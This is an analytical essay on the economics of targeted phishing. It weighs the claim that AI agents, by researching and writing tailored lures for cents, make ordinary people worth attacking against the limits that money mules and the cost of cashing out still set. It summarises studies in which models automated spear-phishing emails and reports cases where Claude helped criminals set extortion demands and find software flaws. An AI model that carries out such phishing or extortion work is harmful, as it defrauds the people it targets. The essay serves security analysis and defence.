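# How AI Agents Change the Economics of Targeted Phishing

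## How targeted phishing works and why it used to be rare

Phishing is a form of online fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted person or organisation to get something from the recipient, usually a password, a payment or a click on a link. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology collects several definitions in NIST's glossary entry on *phishing*, and nearly all of them concern tricking people into giving up sensitive information. Most phishing is generic: the attacker sends one deceptive message, unchanged, to a great many people. Targeted phishing, or spear phishing, is a deceptive message that the attacker tailors to one recipient using facts about that person, such as an employer, a current project or a regular supplier. (When the recipient is a chief executive, a politician or a celebrity, the name changes to whaling, as TechTarget's *spear phishing* explains, but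 the technique is the same.)

Business email compromise is a fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier and gets a company to make or redirect a payment. The same fraud can also be targeted phishing, a term for how the attacker approaches a person rather than how the attacker gets paid. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.046 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, according to *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* by the law firm Adams and Reese. The FBI ranks it second among internet crimes by money lost, behind investment fraud. These figures cannot show how many attempts were made, because hardly anyone files a complaint about an email they ignored.

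Until recently, a person had to research and write each targeted message, and few internet users ever received one. AI agents may change that by doing the work for a few cents. The size of the change depends on why targeted phishing was expensive.

### One campaign, stage by stage

Suppose a fraudster wants a manufacturing company to pay a supplier's invoice into the wrong bank account. The fraudster first has to choose a company that pays large invoices by bank transfer and find the name of someone there who can approve them. If the target is a bad choice, all the later work is wasted.

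The fraudster then does reconnaissance, collecting public facts about the target before writing the message. IBM's *What is spear phishing?* describes extensive research into the target's personal and professional life. The facts are often free, but finding them takes time, and the fraudster has to start again for the next person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, gives the example of a bank account that anyone can get into if they know the name of the owner's dog. Finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

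After gathering the facts, the fraudster writes the lure, which consists of the message and the pretext meant to make the recipient act. The fraudster can write a generic lure once, but must write, or at least adapt, a targeted one for each recipient. Delivery requires an account or domain to send from, sometimes a fake login page, and a message that gets past spam filters. The fraudster can build or buy most of this, or rent it from a phishing-as-a-service business, which supplies ready-made tools and infrastructure.

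If the message arrives, the recipient may click the link or, in an invoice fraud, reply. To make money, the fraudster still has to follow up, which can involve logging in with a stolen password, reading a mailbox to see which payments are due, or answering a cautious accounts clerk's questions. This work is slow, but the fraudster does it only for people who respond.

The last stage is the cash-out, in which the attacker turns stolen access or data into money they can keep. Cormac Herley, one of the two Microsoft researchers, argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) that this is much harder than it looks. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves recruit money mules, who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible one. Each mule can be used only once or twice before transactions start to bounce. According to Herley, mules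 were scarcer than stolen bank passwords. Business email compromise involves fewer steps because the victim sends the money, though the fraudster still needs an account to receive it. The news site CyberScoop reports that wire transfers made up the bulk of this kind of fraud in 2025.

Cisco's *Email Attacks* (2011) gives estimates for these stages in a typical campaign of each kind. The estimates are fifteen years old and come from a company that sold email security, but they show where the money was supposed to come from.

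| | Generic campaign | Targeted campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that filters block | 99% | 99% |
| Share of delivered messages that recipients open | 3% | 70% |
| Share of opened messages that get a click | 5% | 50% |
| Conversion rate (share of clicks that end in a gain) | 50% | 50% |
| Victims | 8 | 2 |
| Value per victim | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of the campaign | $2,000 | $10,000 |
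| Profit | $14,000 | $150,000 |

The targeted campaign's profit depends on each victim being worth $80,000. Its click rate per delivered email is 35%, compared with 0.15% for the generic campaign. But if its two victims had been worth $2,000 each, like those of the generic campaign, it would have taken in $4,000 and lost $6,000. The table also assumes that filters block 99% of both kinds of message, so that only ten of the thousand targeted emails arrive. That looks wrong, because Cisco's own text describes targeted messages as much better at getting through.

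### Fixed cost, marginal cost and what an agent adds

A fixed cost is money or time the attacker spends once, however many targets there are, such as on building a fake login page. The marginal cost is the cost of attacking one more target. For generic phishing, it is close to nothing. MIT CSAIL's *The economics of spam*, a set of lecture notes, gives a retail price of $60 per million spam messages, or six thousandths of a cent each. Cisco's targeted campaign costs $10 per message, including fixed costs spread over the thousand recipients. Cisco lists background research on the recipients among the expenses, along with address lists, malware and websites, but gives no breakdown. Research on individuals is a marginal cost because the attacker has to repeat it for each new target.

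A chatbot that drafts text helps with only one stage of targeted phishing, the writing. Someone still has to find facts about the target, give them to the chatbot, send the message and deal with any reply. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as web search and email to carry out several steps with little or no human direction. It could in principle handle every stage, from searching for the target to answering the reply. A chatbot saves a worker some minutes per target, while an agent might remove the worker from several stages. The attacker would still pay for computing for each target, but much less than for a worker's time.

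### Carl and Klara

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet and many of them neglected basic precautions, but only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. Herley developed his theory to explain this. Security experts usually assumed that an attacker would find any weak point a defender left open, which would have made nearly everyone a victim.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks from non-scalable ones. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people it reaches, so doubling the audience less than doubles the cost. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each person, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. Generic phishing is scalable. Herley's 2014 article classifies targeted phishing as non-scalable because using information about a target takes work for each target.

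Each attacker earns R = N × Y × V, where N is the number of people reached, Y is the yield (the share who become victims) and V is the average value extracted from a victim. Klara is limited by N. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800, and assumes that it just broke even. For the same $2,800, Klara can reach 386 people if she spends an hour on each and her time costs the minimum wage. Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many. The break-even assumption may overstate his reach, because at the retail price in the MIT CSAIL notes, $2,800 would buy only about 47 million emails, which is still around 120,000 times Klara's reach. According to the notes, though, people who ran their own networks of hijacked computers paid much less than the retail price.

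To match Carl on the same budget, Klara has to satisfy

(Y of Klara ÷ Y of Carl) × (V of Klara ÷ V of Carl) ≥ N of Carl ÷ N of Klara.

Klara's advantage in success rate, multiplied by her advantage in value per victim, has to make up for Carl's advantage in reach. If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people and each of Klara's victims is worth 1,000 times as much as one of his, her success rate must be at least ten times his.

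Herley thinks a higher yield alone would not make up for Klara's smaller reach. He cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and targeted ones 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement against a 100,000-fold deficit in reach. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Klara, because Carl's yield outside the laboratory was far below 16%. His spam campaign sold something to about eight recipients in every hundred million. If Klara could extract money from 72% of her 386 people, she would need only about $10 from each of them to match Carl's $2,800. The experiment counted fooling someone as success, which is well short of collecting money, but Herley concedes that Klara may be able to compete if Carl's yield is very low.

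The argument about prices is stronger. When automated attackers all go after the same asset, they produce a glut of it, so stolen passwords and hijacked computers lose value. Carl can make up for this by sending more messages, but Klara can't, because her cost per person stays the same while each victim is worth less.

Carl's campaign earned $0.000008 per email. If adding personal details multiplied the yield by 4.5, each email would earn less than $0.00003 more, and Herley puts the ceiling on the added cost at $0.00002. Any human work would exceed that limit, as would one cent of computing per email. Even cheap personalisation can therefore be too expensive when each sale earns only a share of a $100 pill order.

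### Value that is high, concentrated and visible

Klara therefore has to look for people worth far more than average. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and she can tell from the outside who they are. Wealth and fame do tend to be concentrated in this way. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* states that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. That figure seems low for household wealth, but the argument holds as long as the share is small.

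A hypothetical example combines the conditions. A company has 10,000 employees, 100 of whom can approve payments. Deceiving one of those 100 is worth $20,000 to an attacker, while deceiving any other employee is worth $100. A targeted attack succeeds with one person in a hundred. Research and writing cost $38 per target. One target in ten replies, and following up each reply takes $20 of labour, which adds an average of $2 per target and brings the total cost to $40.

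Attacking an employee who approves payments brings in $200 on average (1% of $20,000), or $160 after costs. Attacking anyone else brings in $1 and loses $39. An attacker who can identify the hundred employees who approve payments earns $16,000 by attacking only them. An attacker who can't identify them has to choose employees at random. Each successful attack then brings in $299 on average, which is $2.99 per attempt, so each attempt loses $37.01. The loss is the same if every employee is worth $299. The company holds the same amount of money in all three cases, but attacking it would be profitable only in the first.

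Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley telling a conference, "Non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks. Every attack costs you something." On this view, most people escaped targeted phishing because they were not worth an hour of an attacker's time, and their own precautions had little to do with it.

### Attackers have false positives too

In practice, attackers can't tell in advance how much each person is worth to them. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) models an attacker who has to guess. Some people in a population are viable, meaning that attacking them produces a net gain, G. Attacking anyone else produces nothing and loses the cost of the attack, C. The non-viable people who get attacked are the attacker's false positives. Being rich does not by itself make a person viable. The richest people in the world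 are easy to identify, but an attacker who gets into an account and cannot move the money out has only wasted time.

Call the share of viable people d, the victim density. Attacking everyone pays if

d > C ÷ (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable, the net gain from a success has to be at least 99 times the cost of an attack. When it is smaller, the attacker has to be choosy, ranking people by how promising they look and attacking from the top down. Near the top of the ranking the viable people are common. Further down, each additional one comes with more and more duds. The attacker's expected return is

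(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N,

where tp is the share of viable people attacked and fp is the share of non-viable people attacked. Profit peaks at the point in the ranking where the next few people cost as much as they bring in. Everyone below that point is left alone, including viable people whom the attacker could have robbed.

Herley considers an attacker who, given one viable and one non-viable person, ranks them correctly 90% of the time, and whose net gain is nine times the cost. When one person in ten is viable, the best strategy is to attack 24.6% of the population, which catches 81.8% of the viable people. When one in a hundred is viable, the best strategy is to attack only 1.63%, which catches 34% of the viable people. The tenfold drop in density cuts the number of victims 24-fold because viable people are both fewer and harder to pick out. The effect grows as viable people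 become rarer. With a gain of 100 times the cost, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

Herley argues that even a very large gain per victim may not make targeted attacks worthwhile, because the attacker can run out of money before the first success. Suppose each attack costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. An attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of going broke without a single success, and can't tell whether the failures come from bad luck or a bad plan. An attacker facing those odds will target only the people most likely to fall for the attack.

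The attacker could also get better at ranking targets. But learning to recognize likely victims requires data on past victims, which is scarce when viable targets are rare and good ranking matters most. The 2014 article illustrates the difficulty. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker needs signs that are about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. The equivalent ratio for mammograms is about 14.5, after decades of research and millions of cases.

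Attackers do even worse when victims are vulnerable to different attacks. If the viable people in Herley's one-in-a-hundred example fell into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack, an attacker who targeted one group at a time would find one-seventeenth as many victims, even though the total number of vulnerable people would be the same. Differences in how companies approve payments may have unintentionally given them some of this protection.

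### Why an absurd opening message can make sense

The title of the 2012 paper refers to emails offering a share of a stolen African fortune. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, so naming it seems a poor choice for someone trying to be believed.

Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, but handling the replies is expensive. The scammer has to correspond with each person who answers, perhaps for weeks, and most of them will realize it is a scam or back out at the final step. A plausible opening would attract many such people, while an absurd one puts them off before the scammer spends time on them. Those who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

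In a hypothetical example, a plausible scam email draws 1,000 replies, ten of which lead to a $1,000 payment. An absurd one draws 50 replies, five of which lead to a payment of the same size. If each reply costs $20 in labour to handle, the plausible email loses $10,000 and the absurd one earns $4,000, with half as many victims.

Herley infers all this from the wording of the emails and a model of costs. The paper contains no scammer's accounts and no test of one wording against another. It does reject the explanation that the scammers are stupid, since the rest of the fraud takes inventiveness and skill in manipulation. The same reasoning applies to any fraud in which messages take little effort to send but the conversations that follow take a lot. In targeted phishing, the attacker instead puts effort into selecting victims beforehand, through reconnaissance, and can then send a message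 that looks entirely reasonable.

### What follows if the cost per target falls

*Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026), a paper on electronic voting, remarks that Herley's view of personalised phishing as unprofitable "might no longer hold true in times of artificial intelligence". It does not pursue the point, but Herley's model is explicit enough to show what would change.

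In the invented company, suppose the cost of research and writing drops from $38 to 50 cents per target, while each reply still takes $20 of human labour. The full cost per target is then $2.50. If the cost of handling a reply also drops to $1, the full cost per target falls to 60 cents.

| Full cost per target | Profit per attempt on someone who approves payments | Profit per attempt on any other employee | Profit per attempt on an employee picked blind |
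|---|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | $160.00 | −$39.00 | −$37.01 |
| $2.50 | $197.50 | −$1.50 | $0.49 |
| $0.60 | $199.40 | $0.40 | $2.39 |

The people who were already worth attacking become only slightly more profitable, and the main change is in the other columns. At $2.50, the attacker no longer needs to know who approves payments, because attacking everyone without that information is barely profitable. Attacking people known to be ordinary employees is profitable only once the follow-up is cheap too.

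Herley's 2012 example supports the same conclusion. When one person in a hundred is viable, the best strategy in the example reaches 34% of viable people. If the attack becomes ten times cheaper and the loot stays the same, the best strategy reaches 81.8% of them, which means 2.4 times as many victims. The share of the whole population attacked rises from 1.63% to about 19%, nearly twelve times as many people. A fall in cost should therefore increase the number of targeted messages much more than the number of successful frauds, and the success rate per attempt should fall.

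Lower reconnaissance costs might also help attackers choose better targets. Herley assumes that assessing people costs little compared with attacking them. That fits many kinds of crime but not targeted phishing, where assessing people is much of the work. An agent that reads a thousand public profiles could rank the people as well as write to them, though it would still have few past victims to learn from. Under one demanding set of assumptions in the 2012 paper, an attacker who ranks pairs correctly 90% of the time attacks about 5% of viable targets, while one who does so 99% of the time attacks 59%.

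Other parts of the model give reasons to doubt a boom in targeted phishing. If anyone can automate it, Klara, the targeted attacker, becomes a mass attacker like Carl, and the kind of glut that lowered the price of stolen passwords should also lower the value of her victims. Money mules would also remain scarce no matter how many people click. And if agents could talk to victims with little human effort, scammers would no longer have a reason to write absurd opening messages, so crude frauds should become more plausible.

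The cost in these formulas covers every stage, from finding a viable target to getting the money out. An attacker who used to spend $38 of every $40 on research and writing gains a lot from an agent that does both for 50 cents, but one who spent $2 on them and the rest on handling replies and moving money gains almost nothing. Only measurement can show which attacker is more typical of real criminals and whether the cost has in fact fallen.

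## The case that AI agents turn targeted phishing into a mass attack

Some security researchers think targeted phishing was expensive mainly because someone had to research each target and write the message, and that AI agents have almost eliminated that expense. They claim an agent can do both for a few cents per person, and that its messages are about as convincing as a skilled human's. If so, attackers can tailor a message to each person and still reach many people, including those who were previously too poor or obscure to be worth targeting.

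Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, make the argument for cybercrime in general, though their paper is mostly about breaking into software. They write that for over a decade, a shortage of skilled people limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic automated attacks. Even agents that are not experts can change this, because an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt can fail most of the time and still profit. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, extends the argument to phishing and to smaller companies, which "no longer need to be individually high-value targets" to receive a message built around their own business. Koch's claim is part of a forecast for 2026 to 2028 and is based on published reports, not new measurements.

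### Four cents instead of half an hour

Good evidence supports the claim about cost. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searched the web for a person, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent a tailored email. Each email cost about four cents in model fees. Two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, spending about 23 minutes on reconnaissance and 10 minutes on writing per target. Four targets are too few for a precise average, but the gap is so wide that the imprecision doesn't matter.

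The agent's profiles were accurate and sufficient 88% of the time, and in 4% of cases it researched the wrong person. The 101 participants had stated their university affiliation and field when they signed up, which made the research easier. A criminal would have to get such details elsewhere, though agents seem able to help with that. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a system by Kim and colleagues that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

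The argument also requires ordinary people to leave enough material online. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) drew 200 accounts at random from a pool of 10,000 public Instagram accounts and found that 10 to 15 posts gave a model enough material for a targeted email. The sample excludes people with private accounts or no account, and the researchers sent no emails to the account holders, so the study shows only that the material is plentiful.

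At four cents per targeted email, almost anyone with a bank account could be worth attacking. Suppose that one email in a thousand ends in a theft, and that research and writing are the attacker's only costs. If each email takes 34 minutes of work at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage in Heiding and colleagues' cost model, it costs nearly $20. The attacker then has to take about $19,600 from each victim to break even, which limits the attack to unusual victims. The break-even amount falls to about $1,300 at the model's global average wage of $2.25 an hour, and to $40 at four cents per email.

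### More phishing, and better phishing

Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) brought this view to business readers in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*. They say attackers once had to choose between phishing that was "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". They argue that language models remove this choice because a model can automate every phase: collecting targets, researching them, writing the emails, sending them, and improving them based on the results. They reported that full automation cut costs by more than 95% and predicted a drastic rise in both the quantity and quality of phishing.

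The cost figure has proved accurate, at least for research and writing. Even at $2.25 an hour, 34 minutes of labour costs $1.27, and replacing it with four cents of computing saves about 97%.

The claim about quality was premature in 2024. The article's summary gives "AI-automated phishing" a 60% success rate, similar to that of human experts. In its main text, the click rates per email sent are 37% for emails that GPT-4 wrote alone, 62% for GPT-4 emails that experts edited, and 74% for emails that experts wrote. The 60% seems to describe the edited emails, which still needed skilled labour. The study behind the article, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), makes the narrower claim that a model and a few data points about the target can replace work that once took substantial time and knowledge.

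Heiding and colleagues also expected models to surpass humans at this work "within the coming years". In the 2026 paper, fully automated emails matched those written by human experts, with both getting a click rate of 54% per email sent. The model that wrote the automated emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than today's best models. This small experiment suggests that models reached parity quickly, but it did not show them surpassing people and cannot show how newer models would perform. The same paper estimates that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to fifty times more profitable.

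### When a machine can hold the conversation

A year before that article, Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that people who tested whether ChatGPT could write a good phishing email were missing the real risk. In their view, scammers were limited by the labour of persuading people, over weeks or months, to send money, not by the number who answered the first message. They accept Herley's explanation that absurd opening messages save labour by putting off sceptics, and conclude that scammers don't need to put anyone off once a machine can hold the conversation.

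In the earlier example of two scam emails, each reply cost $20 to handle, so the plausible email lost money and the absurd one made a profit. If a chatbot handles each reply for $1, the plausible email earns $9,000 and the absurd one $4,950. The plausible email becomes the better choice once handling a reply costs less than about $5.26. The scammer then finds twice as many victims, including people who would have dismissed the Nigerian prince email.

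Schneier and Raghavan add that a model's tendency to make things up confidently is a defect in most uses but helps in a scam, because the model has to keep the conversation going whatever the victim asks. They also point out that data brokers sell detailed files on individuals, which a model could use to personalise the scam.

Much of this was a forecast. Schneier and Raghavan wrote in 2023 that a single scammer with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel, in any language. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reported researchers' argument that chatbots "could soon" take over much of the process. Even in that scenario, a human steps in for the final stage, when the victim is directed to a fake investment site. The long and expensive middle of the scam looks ready for automation, but the complete version Schneier and Raghavan described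 was still a prediction in 2026.

### Tailoring the theft as well as the message

The most ambitious version of the argument covers what happens after the attacker gets in. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, observe that attackers have had to go either deep, with great effort against one valuable target, or wide, with the same attack on millions. They express the attacker's problem in a simple formula:

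value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack.

Because development was expensive, attackers needed many victims, too many to study individually. Ransomware therefore does the same thing to everybody, encrypting their files and demanding payment. An AI model could instead read each victim's messages and work out what that person would pay most to protect. Herley's model mostly treats a victim's value as something an attacker has to find, but here the attacker can raise it. That would also weaken Herley's point about gluts, since an attacker who finds something different in each mailbox is not selling the same stolen passwords as everyone else.

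The researchers tested parts of this idea, using public data, their own files and test accounts.

| Task | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in half a million emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company | Over 600 found, against about 300 for a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms | $60 to $100, against $1.50 |
| Find personal secrets in the same emails | One employee's extramarital affair | Several thousand dollars |
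| Find sensitive financial documents among a million web images | 12 | About $10,000 |
| Find security flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions | 54 reported, of which 19 were real and three serious | $270, plus human checking |
| Send $500 through a bank's website from a victim's open session | The model worked through the site's pages and forms | $3 |

The models could do most of what the researchers asked, but usually at a price no criminal would pay. The search for secrets among 150 employees found one affair, and if it cost $3,000, that was $20 per employee. The bank transfer attack cost only $3, but the bank asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, which would have blocked a real theft. Carlini and colleagues concede that all their attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now".

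They had a model build fake login pages for devices on a local network, but they did not test phishing messages. They describe an attacker who has taken over a victim's computer and uses a model to read the victim's correspondence, pick the contacts most likely to be fooled, and write to them in the victim's style. They call this threat "likely viable today", citing an early version of the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence about phishing emails.

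They also treat errors too lightly for this case. They argue that if 10% of attempts fail because the model makes something up, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. But they also note that when an attacker messages a victim's contacts, one suspicious recipient could warn the victim and ruin the whole attack.

Their forecast depends on falling prices. They cite the research group Epoch AI as finding that the price of a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold over three years. Epoch AI actually reported that range *per year*, so their best evidence is stronger than they say, though Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. At the slowest of those rates, a $3,000 search would cost about $330 a year later. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship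 models showed no clear decline. The two findings are compatible because cheap models keep catching up with the previous year's flagships. Attackers therefore benefit if a 2024 model is good enough for them, but may not if they need the newest one.

Part of the forecast has since come true. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published about three months after the paper, describes a criminal who used the company's model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to set each ransom, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote "profit plans" listing several ways to make money from each victim. Schneier (2025), in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, called this a significant improvement over what was possible a few years earlier. The criminal tailored the theft to each victim much as Carlini and colleagues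 had predicted, but the victims were organisations that could pay six-figure sums. Anthropic does not say how many of them paid.

Models have also become good at finding unknown flaws in popular software, which the paper assumed they could not yet do well in May 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude to find several such flaws in a major security product.

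### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument assumes that research and writing were most of the cost of attacking an ordinary person, so cutting them to four cents makes ordinary people worth attacking. If the money went mainly on handling replies and moving stolen funds, ordinary people remain a poor investment however cheap the email is.

There is much less evidence for this premise than for the price of an email. The phases of phishing that Heiding and colleagues listed in 2024 stop before anyone follows up a click or moves any money. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its profit estimates leave out the time needed to turn a click into revenue and are therefore probably too high. In the example with a break-even point of $40 per victim, suppose that one recipient in a hundred replies and that each reply takes $20 of labour. The cost per target rises from 4 cents to 24 cents,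 and the attacker needs $240 from each victim to break even. An attacker can still make money at that level, but research and writing are now only a sixth of the cost, so further savings on them would hardly help. Schneier and Raghavan avoid this problem by assuming that a machine handles the replies too, which makes their argument stronger but also dependent on a capability that is harder to demonstrate.

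The premise is that the cost of tailoring messages has protected ordinary people. It would be wrong if criminals who were after money and already used agents for research and writing still sent tailored messages only to the sort of people they had always chosen, and generic messages to everyone else. Slow adoption could explain the same pattern among criminals who didn't yet use agents. If the premise is right, tailored messages should start reaching people with little wealth or authority, and the average sum taken from each victim should fall.

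Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that had automated most of its phishing, including setting up the infrastructure, sending the emails and watching for successful break-ins. A human intervened mainly to adjust the workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, still mainly government ministries, embassies, defence companies and the like. This does not refute the claim that AI agents turn targeted phishing into a mass attack, because spies choose people for what they know, and cheaper emails give them no reason to target anyone else.

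Criminals in the same report did run very large searches, but of software rather than people. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Anthropic concludes that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet. This is the main prediction of the mass-attack view, and it has been confirmed for exposed passwords and keys but not yet for people's inboxes. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse, so they cannot show how often criminals now send tailored messages to ordinary people.

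## The case that writing the message was never the main constraint

Sceptics of the mass-attack view argue that writing the email was never the main constraint on phishing, even if an AI agent can research and write a targeted one for four cents. A fraudster also has to get past spam filters, keep a wary victim talking, and end up with money that no bank can take back. If those stages already limit how many frauds succeed, cheaper emails will mostly produce more ignored messages and more stolen passwords that nobody uses.

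Cheaper text helps attackers little if research and writing were only a small part of their costs. Money may not be their only limit, because some of what they need is in short supply. The best-documented example is people who will pass on stolen funds.

### Why a stolen password is not yet money

Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, start from a US consumer protection rule, Regulation E. Under this rule, a customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. The bank has to restore the rest.

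They use this rule to infer how bank transfers must work. Suppose anyone with a password could send money out of an account irreversibly and without a trace. A dishonest customer could then move her savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect the same sum again from the bank. Banks reimburse theft and stay in business, so such transfers must be hard to make. With only a password, a thief can make only transfers that the bank can reverse. For an irreversible one, such as a wire to a foreign account, most banks want the customer to appear in person or confirm by phone.

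A thief could open an account under a false name to receive the stolen money, but that takes forged documents and a visit to a branch, and banks quickly freeze accounts that receive fraudulent transfers. Using a money mule's account is easier. The mule keeps a commission and often believes that forwarding the money is a real work-from-home job. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) traces the money in a $9,000 theft.

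| | Before anyone discovers the fraud | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief ends up with the mule's money and the victim loses nothing. Most mules are poor, though, and if the mule can't repay the $8,100, a bank bears the loss. In effect, the stolen deposit makes the mule look creditworthy for a few days, long enough for the bank to release the money. This makes mules difficult to manage, because if the thief sends too much too quickly, the bank may notice that money is only passing through the account, or the mule may decide to keep it.

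A thief who steals $10,000 by taking $10 at a time, hoping each sum is too small to notice, needs a thousand transfers to go undetected. For even a 50% chance of that, the probability of detection must be below 0.07% per transfer.

### More passwords than anyone can use

Florêncio and Herley describe "a large lake of credentials" that drains through "a narrow pipe of mules", the people who move the stolen money. Researchers who studied Torpig, a single network of hijacked computers, found 8,310 stolen bank passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. At that rate, thieves would have needed some 300,000 mules a year to use every password from that one network. Cisco estimated in 2010 that stolen logins might exceed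 the capacity of available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1.

Suppose a gang can recruit ten money mules a month, and each forwards $8,100 from a single $9,000 transfer. The gang takes in $81,000 a month from ten stolen accounts. If AI agents raise the number of accounts it steals each month from 100 to 1,000, it can still empty only ten of them and still takes in $81,000. The gang saves some money on phishing and can be choosier about which accounts to empty.

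A shortage of mules also affects who is worth attacking. A gang that can move money only ten times a month wants each transfer to be as large as possible, so an account with $300 in it is a poor use of a mule even if the email that gave access to it cost nothing. This counts against the claim that four-cent emails make almost anyone with a bank account a worthwhile target, because the $40 break-even figure behind that claim assumes that the attacker can collect $40 from each victim as often as the opportunity arises.

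The low price of stolen logins seems to support Florêncio and Herley's argument. One seller offered logins to accounts holding $10 million for $500. Even if the asking price were 5% of the balance, which they consider a loose upper limit, whoever emptied the account would keep 95%, so a thief who knew how to empty it would have no reason to sell the login. Hijacked computers were cheap too, selling for $100 to $180 per thousand in a market Herley cites.

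But these are mostly asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley point out that no published study had observed a single sale of stolen logins. In an earlier paper, they had argued instead that prices are low because so many sellers cheat that buyers won't pay much for anything. Both explanations could be true, so the prices alone aren't enough to establish a shortage of mules.

The choice of targets is better evidence. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, whose accounts are designed for sending money to strangers. The four largest US investment firms, which held trillions of dollars, together attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. One of them, Fidelity, protected its accounts with only a username and password, while PayPal offered an additional security code. Attackers seem to have cared more about how easily they could get money out than about how much was there or how easy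 it was to log in. PayPal's popularity may explain part of the difference, since a generic email works best when many recipients have an account.

Thieves who moved money often lost it. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations that Krebs had reported, totalling about $5 million. Banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of that.

### Frauds that need fewer mules

Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to thieves who steal the bank passwords of US consumers, and say they don't claim it applies elsewhere. Targeted phishing often has a different aim. Business email compromise avoids the bank's checks on the customer because an employee makes the payment, and Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. The fraudster still needs a receiving account, but one invoice payment of $120,000 brings in about as much as thirteen transfers of $9,000. The cash-out constraint is therefore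 weakest for the frauds where targeting was already most profitable.

They estimated small-business losses by assuming that one mule could handle at most $10,000. If thieves took that much each year from 1% of the 1.25 million US firms with between 10 and 1,000 employees, the losses would come to $125 million. The losses from business email compromise reported to the FBI for 2025 were about 24 times as large, so a ceiling of $10,000 per theft was not what limited those fraudsters, though the reported losses include bigger companies and come from a different kind of fraud.

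The mule estimates are also about fifteen years old. Thieves now have other ways to move money, including cryptocurrency, so we can't use a ratio from 2010 to judge how scarce mules are in 2026. Extortionists avoid part of the problem of cashing out because their victims choose to pay, and spies avoid all of it because they want information rather than money.

This suggests that cheap targeting is most useful against companies that make large payments, where a fraudster needs few successes and few accounts to receive the money. It still doesn't show that everyone is now worth attacking.

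### What criminals write about AI

If writing and research had been the main obstacle, criminals should have noticed when AI removed it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of this in CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. It holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

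A statistical model sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,600 or so as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples mattered because the language model tended to pick long threads about programming, which alone would have given a misleading picture of what forum members did with AI.

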